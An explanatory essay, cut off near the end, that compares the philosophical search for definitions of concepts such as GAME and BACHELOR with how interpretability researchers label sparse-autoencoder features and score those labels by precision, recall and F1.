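# Why most human concepts lack definitions, and how precise labels for machine features should be

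## What is a definition of a concept, and what is a feature label?

A concept is what a person uses to sort things into a kind and to think about that kind. Philosophers and psychologists usually write concepts in capitals, such as BIRD, GAME and BACHELOR, to distinguish them from the words and from the things themselves. A definition of a concept is a list of conditions that everything under the concept meets and nothing else does. The search for definitions goes back at least to Socrates, who asks what piety is in Plato's *Euthyphro* and rejects a list of pious acts because he wants to know what all pious acts share.

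Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, try to describe what each internal part of a network responds to. Such a description is called a label. Some of these researchers want a label to fit everything that activates the part and nothing else, which is close to what Socrates wanted from Euthyphro.

### The classical theory

The classical theory holds that most concepts have definitions. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, state it in psychological terms as the claim that most concepts, especially those expressed by single words, are mental representations that encode necessary and sufficient conditions for their own application. A condition is necessary if every instance meets it. Conditions are jointly sufficient if whatever meets all of them is an instance. On this account, BACHELOR has the parts NOT MARRIED, MALE and ADULT.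 A husband fails the first condition, an unmarried woman fails the second, and a six-year-old boy fails the third. Anyone who meets all three is a bachelor. The conditions for TRIANGLE are being a closed plane figure and having exactly three straight sides. A concept's extension is the set of things it applies to (for TRIANGLE, all triangles), and a correct definition picks out exactly that set.

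A trait that every member of a category happens to share may still not belong in the category's definition. *The Classical View*, a chapter of Edward Smith and Douglas Medin's 1981 book on the psychology of categories, gives the example of wedding bands. Even if no bachelor wore one, going without a band would not be part of what makes a man a bachelor. Philosophers test whether a trait belongs in a definition by imagining cases. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts*, a correct definition has no possible counterexamples, so one conceivable bachelor with a wedding band is enough to rule the trait out. Some classical theorists also require a definition to settle, for every case, whether or not the concept applies.

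Psychologists call having four sides a "feature" of squares and having feathers a "feature" of birds, and Laurence and Margolis remark that even within the study of concepts the word has both a wide and a narrow use. In interpretability, a feature is a unit inside a network. This report therefore calls the psychologists' features "attributes" and uses "feature" only for the units inside a network.

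The classical theory lasted as long as it did because one simple structure explained so much. If a concept is made of simpler parts, a person learns it by putting those parts together. John Locke held in the seventeenth century that people build even their most difficult ideas by joining ideas that come from the senses or from the mind's own operations. Laurence and Margolis also cite a modern version by Eve Clark, from 1973, about how children learn the word "brother". A child starts with only MALE and NOT ADULT, later drops the age restriction, and adds SIBLING and a component that makes the relation reciprocal. Sorting is the same process in reverse. To decide whether something is a chair, a person checks it for a seat, a back, legs and whatever else the definition contains.

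The theory also explained why some inferences need no evidence. From "Smith is a bachelor" it follows that Smith is a man, and nobody has to survey bachelors to find out. From "Smith is a weight-lifter" it does not follow. On the classical theory the difference is that BACHELOR has MAN inside it and WEIGHT-LIFTER does not. The linguist and philosopher Jerrold Katz gave CHAIR ten components, among them ARTIFACT, FURNITURE, PORTABLE and SOMETHING WITH LEGS, and used them to explain why anyone who knows that there is a chair in the room may conclude that there is an artifact in the room, a piece of furniture, and so on down the list. (A cinema seat bolted to the floor already looks awkward for PORTABLE.)

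The last thing to explain is reference, or what a concept is about. A person who takes a bat for a bird has made a mistake, and a theory of concepts should explain what the mistake is. On the classical theory, BIRD refers to whatever satisfies its definition, and a bat doesn't satisfy it. Laurence and Margolis think this account of reference unifies the theory, because the same conditions that people assemble when they learn a concept, check when they sort things and unpack when they reason also determine what the concept refers to. They add a fifth benefit, an account of when a person is justified in applying a concept. Without definitions, each of these things needs a new explanation, and a single explanation may not cover them all.

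The first serious challenges to the theory that concepts have definitions came in the 1950s, when Ludwig Wittgenstein claimed that no condition is common to everything people call a game. Psychologists began to challenge the theory in the 1970s. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as almost universally rejected in psychology and cognitive science, though some philosophers still defend qualified versions of it.

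### What a feature is

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token. The individual numbers come from units called neurons. Neurons proved a poor first choice for labeling because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and the requests that browsers send to web servers. The usual explanation is that a network carries more distinct signals than it has neurons, so the signals overlap. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still describes this as a hypothesis.

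A sparse autoencoder is a device for pulling the signals apart. It is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. One half, the encoder, rewrites a list of activations as a much longer list on which nearly every entry is zero. The other half, the decoder, rebuilds the original from the few entries that remain. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt list and, in the standard design, also penalises the total size of the entries in the long one, which drives most of them to zero. In one line:

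x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₙ(x)dₙ

Here x is the list of activations at one point in a text, each d is a fixed direction in the space of such lists, f₁(x) is how strongly feature 1 is active on x, and so on for the other features, and b is a constant. A feature is one of these directions together with its strength, which varies with x. Bricken and colleagues decomposed the activations of 512 neurons into 4,096 features in the run they studied most closely. Later autoencoders have hundreds of thousands or millions of features.

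Human categories play no part in this training. Barez and colleagues nonetheless define a feature as a structure associated with a concept, whose activity predicts the concept and causally affects the concept's expression. This definition assumes that every feature matches a concept. Where that match is in doubt, it is safer to call any unit the autoencoder learns a feature, whether or not it corresponds to a concept that anybody has.

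### How a feature gets its label

A hundred thousand features are too many to label by hand. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for automated labeling, in which one language model writes the label and another model, or a second copy of the first, scores it. That work was on neurons, and OpenAI released GPT-4's explanations for all 307,200 neurons in the older GPT-2.

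Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a version for autoencoder features. They ran the model under study over ten million tokens of text to collect each feature's activating examples, the inputs on which it is active. For each feature, they showed another model, Llama 3.1 70b, forty of these examples, each 32 tokens long, with the active tokens and their activation strengths marked, and asked for a concise description of what the examples had in common.

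Feature labels vary in precision. One label reads "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence", which a reader could apply to new text fairly easily. Another begins "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts", which seems to cover nearly every noun. Part of the variation comes from the choice of snippets. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from the strongest examples were concise and specific but failed to cover weaker activity, while labels written from the whole range covered more but were sometimes too broad to be useful. Sampling across the range is still common. *DECODE* (2026), a system for diagnosing failures of automated labelling, takes five examples from each of four levels of strength and collects three independent labels for every feature.

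To score a label, the original method has a model read it and predict how strongly the neuron will respond to each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. Paulo and colleagues prefer a simpler test called detection, in which the scoring model sees the label and a mixed set of passages and has to identify the ones that activate the feature. They reason that a feature is inactive on nearly all text, so the main thing to know is when it is active, and a label should work as a yes-or-no classifier. The label about feminine pronouns scored 0.95 on detection, and the one about nouns scored 0.68.

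Scores of this kind are better evidence about a large batch of labels than about any single label. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text, the random draw of examples, the labelling model and the wording of the label. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the design of the autoencoder did. On three of the four scoring methods, including detection, the ten best features under one random draw overlapped with the ten best under another about as much as expected by chance, though the averages held fairly steady.

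### The definitional standard

Yes-or-no scoring implies a picture of the perfect label. Take all the inputs under test. The label fits some of them, and the feature is active on some of them. A label meets the definitional standard when these are the same inputs:

{x : the label fits x} = {x : the feature is active on x}

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, read an explanation as the claim that a neuron activates on all and only the strings that the explanation picks out, and then measure how far the claim falls short. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) had already described a good explanation as one that identifies the same inputs for which the neuron activates. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat both human concepts and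 features as sets of inputs, and compare this to the philosophical view that a concept is its extension. They measure mismatch by the symmetric difference, the inputs that belong to one set but not the other, which must be empty under the definitional standard.

In some respects the equation is easier to satisfy than the requirements of a classical definition. It concerns only extensions, and different concepts can have the same extension. For example, every triangular figure is trilateral and vice versa, but thinking of three angles differs from thinking of three sides. In practice, the equation also covers only the inputs that somebody has run, whereas a philosopher's definition must hold in every imaginable case. A list of the activating inputs would satisfy the equation too, though Socrates rejected lists as definitions. A label must therefore also be short, to rule out such lists.

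Real labels make two kinds of error, which precision and recall measure. Precision is the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the feature. Recall is the share of inputs activating the feature that fit the label. Huang and colleagues use the label "years between 2000 and 2003" as an illustration. Suppose it fits four of the test strings (2000, 2001, 2002 and 2003), while the feature is active on five (2001, 2002, 2003, 2004 and "pizza"). Three strings are on both lists. Precision is 3/4, or 0.75, because the label wrongly includes 2000, and recall is 3/5, or 0.6, because it leaves out 2004 and "pizza". These figures depend on how "between" is read, since it may or may not include the end points. Huang and colleagues decided that it does, and observed that explanations often need explanations of their own.

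F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is about 0.67 here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a label can't score well on recall alone. For example, the label "any text" has perfect recall for every feature. If a feature is active on one input in a thousand, that label's precision is 0.001. The ordinary average of its precision and recall is about 0.5, but its F1 is about 0.002. F1 is 1 only when the label describes exactly the inputs that activate the feature, so the definitional standard requires an F1 of 1.

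Philosophers have long sorted failed definitions in the same way, as too broad or too narrow, but without calculating precision and recall. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "a four-sided, closed plane figure" too broad as a definition of SQUARE because it includes trapezoids. In the terms above, it has full recall and poor precision. Requiring the figure to be red and have equal sides and angles makes the definition too narrow, because it then fits only squares but excludes blue ones.

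Precision also depends heavily on how many inactive inputs the test includes. When comparing ways of writing labels, Paulo and colleagues scored each feature on 100 activating and 100 non-activating examples, although they report that a feature is active on less than 0.01 per cent of the relevant passages. A label that fits 90 per cent of the activating passages and, by mistake, 1 per cent of the others would have a precision of about 0.99 on this balanced test. On ordinary text, with one activating passage in ten thousand, its precision would fall below 0.01 because false matches would far outnumber correct ones.

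Activation is a matter of degree, so whether a feature counts as "active" depends on a threshold. Huang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues set it at zero. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* allows either zero or a percentile specific to the neuron, and some autoencoders learn a separate threshold for each feature during training. The choice can greatly affect how well a label scores. Bricken and colleagues describe a feature that responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens. Of the tokens on which the feature is active at all, 81 per cent are Arabic; the figure is 25 per cent where the feature is barely active and 98 per cent where its strength is above 5. (They call this share the feature's specificity, since they ask how well the feature detects Arabic. When we ask how well the label describes the feature, the same share is the label's recall.)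 Raising the threshold from zero to 5 therefore raises the recall of the label "Arabic script" from 0.81 to 0.98. It cannot raise precision, because the label still fits the same Arabic tokens and fewer of them now count as active. Precision was already imperfect at zero, since in a sample of text the feature was inactive on the Arabic prefix for "the", where a different Arabic-script feature was active.

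If most of the human concepts from which people make labels have no definitions, is it reasonable to demand that a machine feature's label fit all and only the inputs that activate the feature? If not, what should a good label do instead?

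## Why did Wittgenstein think that "game" cannot be defined?

The most famous argument against definitions fills a few pages of Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, published in 1953, two years after he died. Wittgenstein has been comparing the uses of language to games, and in §65 an imagined critic complains that he has never said what all language has in common. He admits this, because he thinks that nothing is common to everything people call language. He thinks people use one word for all these activities because they are related to one another in many different ways, and he uses games as an example of how that can happen.

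### The search for a common property

In §66, Wittgenstein asks what board games, card games, ball games and Olympic games have in common. He tells the reader to look for a shared feature rather than assume there must be one because they are all called games. On amusement, he only invites the reader to compare chess with noughts and crosses. Not all games involve competition between players, because patience has only one player. Nor do they all involve winning and losing, because a child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it does neither. Skill and luck play very different parts in different games, and skill at chess is little like skill at tennis. Ring-a-ring-a-roses, where children dance in a circle, has amusement but hardly any of the other features.

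Each counterexample is something that people call a game but that lacks a proposed property, which shows that the property isn't necessary. This reasoning soundly rules out the properties Wittgenstein tests, but he tests only a handful, most of them visible to anyone who watches a game. All games might still share a subtler property.

Instead, he finds a network of similarities that overlap and criss-cross. In §67 he calls them family resemblances, because relatives resemble each other in build, eye colour, gait and temperament without all sharing any one trait. He also compares the concept of number to a thread, whose strength comes from many overlapping fibres rather than from one fibre running its whole length.

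The philosopher Renford Bambrough drew the pattern as a diagram in a 1960 article, which Hommen (2025), in *Family resemblance and the problem of universals*, reproduces and partly defends. Five items each have four of five properties:

| Item | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| b | yes | – | yes | yes | yes |
| c | yes | yes | – | yes | yes |
| d | yes | yes | yes | – | yes |
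| e | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |

Any two items share three properties, but no property belongs to all five. Someone who had seen only b, c, d and e would notice that all four have A and might take A for the definition, but item a lacks it. Bambrough concluded that such a shared property may be incidental, like a bachelor's lack of a wedding band.

In §67, Wittgenstein considers the objection that games do have something in common, namely the disjunction of all their common properties. Every game, on this view, is competitive, or amusing, or skilful, and so on. He answers that this is playing with words. One might as well say that something runs through a whole thread, namely the continuous overlapping of its fibres.

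The reply is too quick. "Has A or B or C or D or E" fits all five items in the table, but it is far too broad to be a definition because it also fits anything with just one of the properties. "Has at least four of A, B, C, D and E" fits all five items and excludes anything with three properties or fewer, and it is a definition if four is the minimum for membership. A family resemblance can therefore have an exact definition if the list of properties is complete and somebody has fixed how many are enough.

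Wittgenstein needs a further premise, which he gives in §68. His critic proposes that "number" covers the cardinal numbers, the rational numbers, the real numbers and so on, and that "game" is likewise the sum of its sub-kinds. Wittgenstein replies that this need not be so. People can use "number" for a strictly limited concept, but they can also use it without a fixed boundary on what counts as a number, and they use "game" in this second way.

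### Blurred edges

Wittgenstein says that nobody can give the boundary of the concept "game" because nobody has drawn one. Anyone may draw one for a special purpose, but people already used the word without one, just as they could measure a field in paces before anyone fixed a pace at 75 centimetres. When the critic objects that the word is then unregulated, Wittgenstein replies that tennis is a game with rules even though no rule specifies how high to throw the ball.

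People can also teach the word "game" without saying exactly what counts as one. In §69, Wittgenstein imagines explaining what a game is by describing several and adding "This and similar things are called 'games'". The teacher knows no more than that himself, so he isn't holding anything back. In a note beside §70, a man asks someone to show the children a game, then objects when that person teaches them to gamble with dice, saying he didn't mean that sort of game. He is right about what he meant, even though he hadn't thought about dice when he asked.

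In §71 Wittgenstein responds to the logician Gottlob Frege, who compared a concept to an area and held that an area with vague boundaries is no area at all. Wittgenstein imagines standing in a city square, pointing, and telling someone "Stand roughly there". The instruction works well without an exact boundary. He thinks examples explain "game" in the same way, because the learner is meant to go on and use them in a certain way. They aren't a second-best method for a teacher who can't put the common feature into words, and a learner can misunderstand a general definition too.

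The claim that games have no common property and the claim that GAME has no sharp boundary don't imply each other. TALL has no sharp boundary even though all tall people share the property of exceeding some ordinary height, and the items in Bambrough's table have no common property even though "at least four of five" bounds them sharply. Neither claim is enough by itself to rule out a definition. For example, a blurred concept can have a definition whose terms blur in the same places, as "adult" does in the definition of "bachelor". Wittgenstein therefore needs both claims. If games have no common property and the list of relevant similarities is open, a definition can say little more than "things sufficiently like these", which is roughly the explanation he gave.

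In §76, Wittgenstein adds an argument that doesn't depend on a survey of games. If someone else drew a sharp boundary around "game", he says, he could not recognise it as the one he had always wanted to draw, because he had not wanted to draw any. The new concept would be similar to his own but not the same, because an exact definition settles cases that ordinary use leaves open.

People may follow an exact rule for using "game" without being able to state it. Wittgenstein considers this in §75 and replies that he can fully express his knowledge of what a game is by giving examples, drawing analogies and saying what he would scarcely call a game. He asserts this more than he proves it. Native speakers follow many grammatical rules that they can't state, so their inability to state a rule for "game" is weak evidence that none exists.

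### Knowledge, painting and bachelors

The failure to define "game" matters mainly because Laurence and Margolis describe a long record of similar failures, including some with words that philosophers have worked very hard to define.

The definition of knowledge as justified true belief once looked promising. Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963, and Laurence and Margolis retell a later one about tennis. Henry watches the Wimbledon final on television, sees McEnroe beat Connors and concludes that McEnroe is this year's champion. But the cameras have failed, and he is watching a recording of last year's final. Meanwhile, McEnroe is beating Connors again in this year's final. Henry's belief is true and he has good reason to hold it, but hardly anyone would say he knows it. Philosophers have since proposed many extra conditions but have agreed on none.

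In 1981 Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, tried to define the verb "paint", even allowing himself to use the noun "paint" in the definition. He began with "to cover something with paint". But when a paint factory explodes and covers the bystanders in paint, it doesn't paint them, so the definition needs an agent. An agent who kicks over a bucket and covers his shoes hasn't painted them either, so he must do it intentionally. Michelangelo intentionally covered the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel with paint, but Fodor holds that he was painting a picture on the ceiling, not painting the ceiling. The agent's main intention must therefore be to cover the thing with paint. But when Michelangelo dips his brush, his main intention is to cover its tip with paint, and he isn't painting the brush. Fodor gave up at this point, though Laurence and Margolis doubt that his counterexamples are entirely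 fair, because "Michelangelo is painting his brush" may be an odd thing to say without being false.

Even "bachelor" has doubtful cases. The Pope, Robinson Crusoe, and a man who has lived with his partner for years without marrying her are all unmarried men, but it is unclear whether they are bachelors. The linguist George Lakoff kept the definition and argued that these cases are doubtful because "bachelor" presupposes a simplified picture of social life that these men don't fit.

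These failures are of different kinds, and only some of them support Wittgenstein. Gettier's cases show that justification, truth and belief are not together sufficient for knowledge, but they are compatible with the view that all knowledge is true and believed by whoever has it. KNOWLEDGE may therefore lack a definition even though all cases of it have properties in common, whereas Wittgenstein found no property common to all games. The Pope is also a less clear counterexample than Henry, because people agree that Henry doesn't know but hesitate over the Pope. We would expect such hesitation over any concept with blurred edges, whether or not it has a definition.

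The failure to find a definition doesn't prove that none exists. Laurence and Margolis concede that definitions may be harder to write than anyone supposed. Repeated failures by able people are still evidence that there is none, but one successful definition would count for more.

### Suits's definition of a game

Bernard Suits, a philosopher at the University of Waterloo in Canada, tried to give a successful definition of "game", first in *What Is a Game?* (1967) and then in his book *The Grasshopper* (1978). In the earlier paper, he proposes definitions and tests them against counterexamples, as Fodor did with "paint", but unlike Fodor he arrives at a definition.

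Suits considers three ideas about what makes something a game, and tests each against a counterexample. The first is that players deliberately choose inefficient means, as runners do when they go all the way round a track instead of cutting across the middle. Poker seems to refute this. A player who collects an old debt at the table, or hits another player on the head and takes his money, leaves richer but has not won at poker. Winning means gaining money by the permitted means, and a good player uses those as efficiently as possible. The second idea is that obeying the rules is part of the goal of a game. But a man who wants to save a colleague from a murderer without killing anybody has also made a rule part of his goal, and he isn't playing a game. The third idea is that the rules of a game never come before everything else in life. Against this, Suits imagines a racing driver who is still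 playing a game, though monstrously, when he runs over a child because swerving off the track would disqualify him.

The remaining condition is a limit on the means. High jumpers want to get to the other side of the bar but refuse to use a ladder. In Suits's 1978 definition, to play a game is to try to bring about a state of affairs that can be described without mentioning the game (a ball in a hole, a body beyond a bar), using only means that the rules permit. The rules forbid more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones, and the player accepts them just because they make the activity possible. A 2019 New Statesman article that defends Suits against Wittgenstein gives the short form as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

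This definition is much better than Wittgenstein's remarks would lead a reader to expect. It covers the card game patience, because the player wants the pack in order but may not simply sort it. It doesn't require an opponent, a ball or a particular mixture of skill and luck. In his preface, Suits says Wittgenstein saw very little because he had decided beforehand that games were indefinable. That criticism is fair, given how few properties Wittgenstein examines in §66.

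Suits's definition still faces counterexamples. *A critique of Suits's (alleged) counterexample to Wittgenstein's position on the definability of 'game'* names two games that the definition leaves out. Ring-a-ring-a-roses has no goal apart from the dance. Simple catch has no rules, since a parent who tells a child to throw the ball back is describing what to do, and any "rules of catch" would be a summary written afterwards. Races, the high jump and competitive swimming meet Suits's conditions, but the critique denies that they are games in the ordinary sense of the word. *On the Concept of a Game* also concludes that the conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient.

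The races are the weaker objection. Wittgenstein put the Olympic games on his own list, and speakers who hesitate to call the marathon a game are considering a borderline case. Ring-a-ring-a-roses is harder to dismiss because it was one of his original examples. A defender of Suits's definition can say that it is play and not a game. This is partly right, since Wittgenstein was writing about the German word "Spiel", as the games researcher Juul points out in *What is a Game redux*, and "Spiel" covers play as well as games. The philosopher Colin McGinn goes further and maintains that Suits captures the essence of games and not the common usage of the word. But this assumes that games have an essence, which is the point in dispute. If defenders may set aside whatever ordinary speakers call a game whenever it doesn't fit, no counterexample could refute the definition. It would then be the kind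 of boundary that §76 describes, which is sharp and useful but doesn't quite match the everyday concept.

Suits's definition has not ended the search. The game scholar Arjoranta cites eleven attempts from 1970 to 2012, and mentions gambling and role-playing games as borderline cases. People who study games evidently find definitions useful, and they keep writing new ones.

### What makes a resemblance count?

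If Suits's definition fails and only resemblance unites games, it is hard to see why anything wouldn't count as a game, since any two things resemble each other in some respect. Al Zoubi's *Wittgenstein and Family Concepts* (2016) sets out this objection and the replies to it. The simplest reply is that only relevant similarities count. But Wittgenstein himself lists winning and losing among the features that some games share, and battles and contests for jobs also have winners and losers. Hommen relays another example, in which poker players and stock traders both use real money, but trading isn't a game.

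A second reply is historical. People extend a word to a new thing only if it resembles something the word already covers, but they don't have to extend it to everything with such a resemblance. Al Zoubi objects that this describes the outcome but doesn't explain why "game" spread to some activities with winners and not to others.

One remaining kind of answer comes from psychology, where Eleanor Rosch ran experiments on how people group things. The other is based on what people want from their categories. Bambrough imagines islanders whose words for trees ignore botanical species. They may speak of boat-building trees and house-building trees, so a plantation that looks mixed to a botanist is all of one kind to them. Height and thickness are relevant similarities because of what the islanders build.

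This answer explains why some resemblances count, but it creates a problem that its supporters tend to overlook. All boat-building trees share the property of being good for building boats. The more a shared purpose determines what belongs in a category, the more the category seems to have a definition based on use, though perhaps a blurred one.

McGinn raises a related objection to the metaphor in *Family Resemblance*. People belong to a family by descent, not because they look alike. Their likeness results from descent, and a stranger with the same nose is not a relative. Families therefore have the hidden unity that Wittgenstein denied to games. Al Zoubi would read the metaphor more loosely, since Wittgenstein speaks of "relationships" as well as similarities, and kinds of number may be connected more through operations such as addition and multiplication than through any likeness.

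Whatever the bond is, it must do more than a list does. *Philosophical Investigations 65ff*, an essay on these remarks, quotes Bambrough's test case, in which he gives the name "alpha" to the star Sirius, his fountain pen, the Parthenon, the colour red, the number five and the letter Z. However many alphas a learner has met, he can't tell what the next one will be. With games he usually can. (A polysemantic neuron that responds to academic citations and to Korean text may be closer to "alpha" than to "game".)

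### What was Wittgenstein claiming?

Bambrough thought Wittgenstein's point applied to every general word. He argued that even "brother" has no final definition, because anyone who defines it as "male sibling" must then define "male" and "sibling", then the words in those definitions, and so on without end. Hommen answers that even if the explanations never end, every brother is still a male sibling. Wittgenstein himself called the concept of a cardinal number strictly bounded. Al Zoubi accordingly reads the remarks on games as counterexamples to the claim that there must always be a common feature, and the critique of Suits holds that Wittgenstein objected only to the idea that every definition must state an essence, not to definitions themselves.

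Hommen reads the remarks as mainly about what a speaker has to know. People use "game" correctly without knowing any feature that all games share, so understanding a word doesn't require knowing a definition. Knowing a definition isn't enough either, because a person can misapply it. This reading fits §§69–75 well and makes the argument much harder to refute. Even if Suits's definition were perfect, people would still have talked competently about games for centuries before 1967, and children would still learn the word without it.

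Bambrough had written that games have something in common, namely that they are games. Most readers found this empty, but Hommen goes further and thinks Wittgenstein believed it. On this interpretation, games resemble each other as light blue and dark blue do, without sharing a separable ingredient. They have a playful nature that competent speakers recognise but cannot break down into shared or overlapping properties. Poker, unlike stock trading, is a game because its players use money playfully.

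The proposal excludes the stock traders, but it gives no way to settle a disputed case. Hommen can appeal only to the judgment of competent speakers, who may well disagree about whether an amateur who trades shares for the thrill is playing a game. The proposal would also make it pointless to search for a better description of games, because the only fully accurate label for them would be the word "game".

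## What did experiments find about how people sort things into categories?

Wittgenstein and most of his critics relied on their own sense of how people use the word "game". In the 1970s, psychologists began collecting judgments from large numbers of people instead. They asked what the members of a category have in common, how good an example each member is, and whether borderline cases belong in the category.

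### Typicality and shared attributes

People readily say how typical a thing is of its category. When Eleanor Rosch had people rate fruits from 1 (the best examples) to 7 in 1973, apples averaged 1.3, plums 2.3, figs 4.7 and olives 6.2, as Laurence and Margolis report. People also sort typical members faster and with fewer mistakes. For example, they confirm that an apple is a fruit faster than they confirm that a pomegranate is. Psychologists call these findings typicality effects. The classical theory gives no obvious reason to expect them, because everything that meets a definition meets it equally.

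Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, studied what makes some members of a category more typical than others. They used twenty members of each of six categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing). The furniture ranged from typical items, such as chairs and sofas, to atypical ones, such as vases and telephones. Each of 400 students was given six items, one from each category, and had 90 seconds per item to list its attributes. Two judges then removed attributes that were plainly false. If an attribute listed for one item plainly applied to another, they added it to the other item's list too.

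An attribute's weight is the number of items in the category that have it. An item's family resemblance score is the sum of the weights of its attributes. The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a category that Rosch and Mervis made up from strings of letters, where each letter counts as an attribute:

| String | Weights of its letters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| JXPHM | 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 | 15 |
| XPHMQ | 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 5 | 19 |
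| PHMQB | 3 + 4 + 5 + 5 + 4 | 21 |
| HMQBL | 4 + 5 + 5 + 4 + 3 | 21 |
| MQBLF | 5 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 | 19 |
| QBLFS | 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 | 15 |

M occurs in five of the six strings, so its weight is 5. J occurs in only one, so its weight is 1. No letter occurs in all six. The two middle strings score highest because they are made of the most common letters.

For the real categories, Rosch and Mervis ranked the twenty items in each by this score and compared that ranking with one based on other people's ratings of typicality. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. Items that shared more attributes with the rest of their category tended to be rated as more typical.

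The lists also test Wittgenstein's claim that the members of a category don't need to have anything in common. In four of the six categories, only one attribute applied to all twenty items, and in the other two none did. Three of the four common attributes were also true of many things outside the category. For example, people eat many things besides fruit. This search was far wider than Wittgenstein's, but it covered only what students think of in ninety seconds. Such a list might well omit a botanist's definition of a fruit as the part of a plant that carries its seeds. Rosch and Mervis concede that an ingenious philosopher can always invent defining attributes.

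People who heard about these results generally insisted that the members of a category must have many attributes in common, even when they couldn't name one that had no counterexample. Rosch and Mervis plausibly attribute this to people thinking of a category's most typical members. The five most typical vehicles shared 36 attributes and the five least typical shared 2. For clothing the numbers were 21 and 0, and for fruit 16 and 0. Someone who hears "fruit" thinks of apples and oranges, which have a lot in common, and assumes the same is true of olives.

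These correlations can't show that shared attributes cause typicality, since the students had known the categories all their lives. Rosch and Mervis therefore taught thirty students new categories of letter strings, with the letters of each string in scrambled order. In categories built like the one in the table, students made an average of 2.8 errors while learning the two central strings and 5.5 on the two outermost. After practice, they still recognised the central strings faster (560 milliseconds against 692) and ranked them as better examples.

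In another set, every string had the same score, and the students' errors, speeds and rankings did not differ reliably from string to string. Bambrough's table of five items and five properties has the same structure. Each item has four of the properties, and each property belongs to four of the items, so every item scores 16. We would therefore expect no item to seem more typical than the rest, which means that a family resemblance category can lack a most typical member.

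Typical members also have less in common with neighbouring categories. The more attributes a pictured chair shared with sofas, stools and cushions, the less typical people judged it to be, with a correlation of –0.67. For cars, compared with trucks, buses and motorcycles, the correlation was –0.86. Rosch and Mervis also produced this effect in the laboratory. They had new students learn to tell the strings that had all seemed equally typical from a category with some of the same letters. The students made an average of 7.1 errors on the strings that shared the fewest letters with the other category, and 12.6 on those that shared the most. How typical a thing seems depends partly on what people are distinguishing it from.

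### Prototype theory

Prototype theory builds on these findings and holds that a concept is a summary of the attributes that members of a category tend to have, with some weighted more than others. Klein, in the textbook chapter *Concepts*, uses BIRD as an example. Wings and feathers have a very high weight, eating worms has a lower one, and living in Antarctica has a lower one still, though not zero, because some birds live there. James Hampton, a psychologist who has defended the theory for decades, writes in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* (1998) that a prototype concept has three parts: the summary, a way to measure how similar a thing is to the summary, and a threshold. A person counts a thing as a bird if its similarity to the summary reaches the threshold.

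If this is right, typical members are the ones most similar to the summary, and people accept them quickly because their similarity is far above the threshold. No single attribute is necessary, because other attributes can make up for a missing one. Things near the threshold should be hard to classify. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership and Vagueness*, argues that the theory's central ideas are enough to explain both typicality and people's sense that membership comes in degrees.

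The theory goes further than Rosch and Mervis did, since they presented family resemblance as a description of how categories are structured and not of what happens in people's heads. A rival account, exemplar theory, holds that people store no summary at all. They remember particular vegetables and compare a new thing on the plate with those. Both theories explain typicality effects and both do without definitions, so the choice between them matters little here. (Prototype theory also has trouble with combined concepts such as PET FISH, which Fodor used against it.)

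If similarity to the summary determines both typicality and membership, as prototype theory holds, people should never accept a less typical thing as a member more often than a more typical one. Testing this requires asking people to judge membership as well as rate typicality.

### Borderline cases

McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, gave thirty Princeton students 540 pairs, such as "apple–fruit", and asked whether the first thing belonged to the second category. A few weeks later, the same students judged all the pairs again. Another 24 students rated how typical each thing was of its category. Nearly everybody said both times that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber is not. Students disagreed with one another about things of intermediate typicality, such as bookends, and often changed their own answers between sessions.

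The second session is important because people could disagree with each other even if each had an exact definition of furniture that differed slightly from everyone else's. But a person who applied a fixed definition correctly would not call bookends furniture one month and deny it the next. Carelessness doesn't explain the changes either, because the same students were consistent about chairs and cucumbers. Hampton (2024), in *Varieties of Natural Concepts*, adds that people generally agree with themselves more than with others. The disagreement therefore seems to come from both lasting differences between people and wavering within each person.

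In his 1998 paper, Hampton used these data to test the prediction of prototype theory. Across 482 items in 17 categories, the correlation between an item's typicality and the share of students who accepted it as a member was 0.89. He then adjusted the ratings for differences between the categories' lists and fitted a curve:

z = –2.91 + 0.57 × typicality

Typicality here runs from about 1 to 10, and the normal distribution converts z into a share of "yes" answers. The curve predicts about 26 per cent "yes" answers at a typicality of 4, just under half at 5, about 86 per cent at 7 and about 99 per cent at 9. The predictions accounted for some 86 per cent of the variation in the answers, and they were still good when Hampton left out all the clear cases. Membership rises gradually with typicality, without a sudden jump. Hampton notes that the items that divided the group were also the ones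 on which individuals changed their minds, which suggests that the gradual rise doesn't come only from averaging over people who each have a sharp threshold in a different place.

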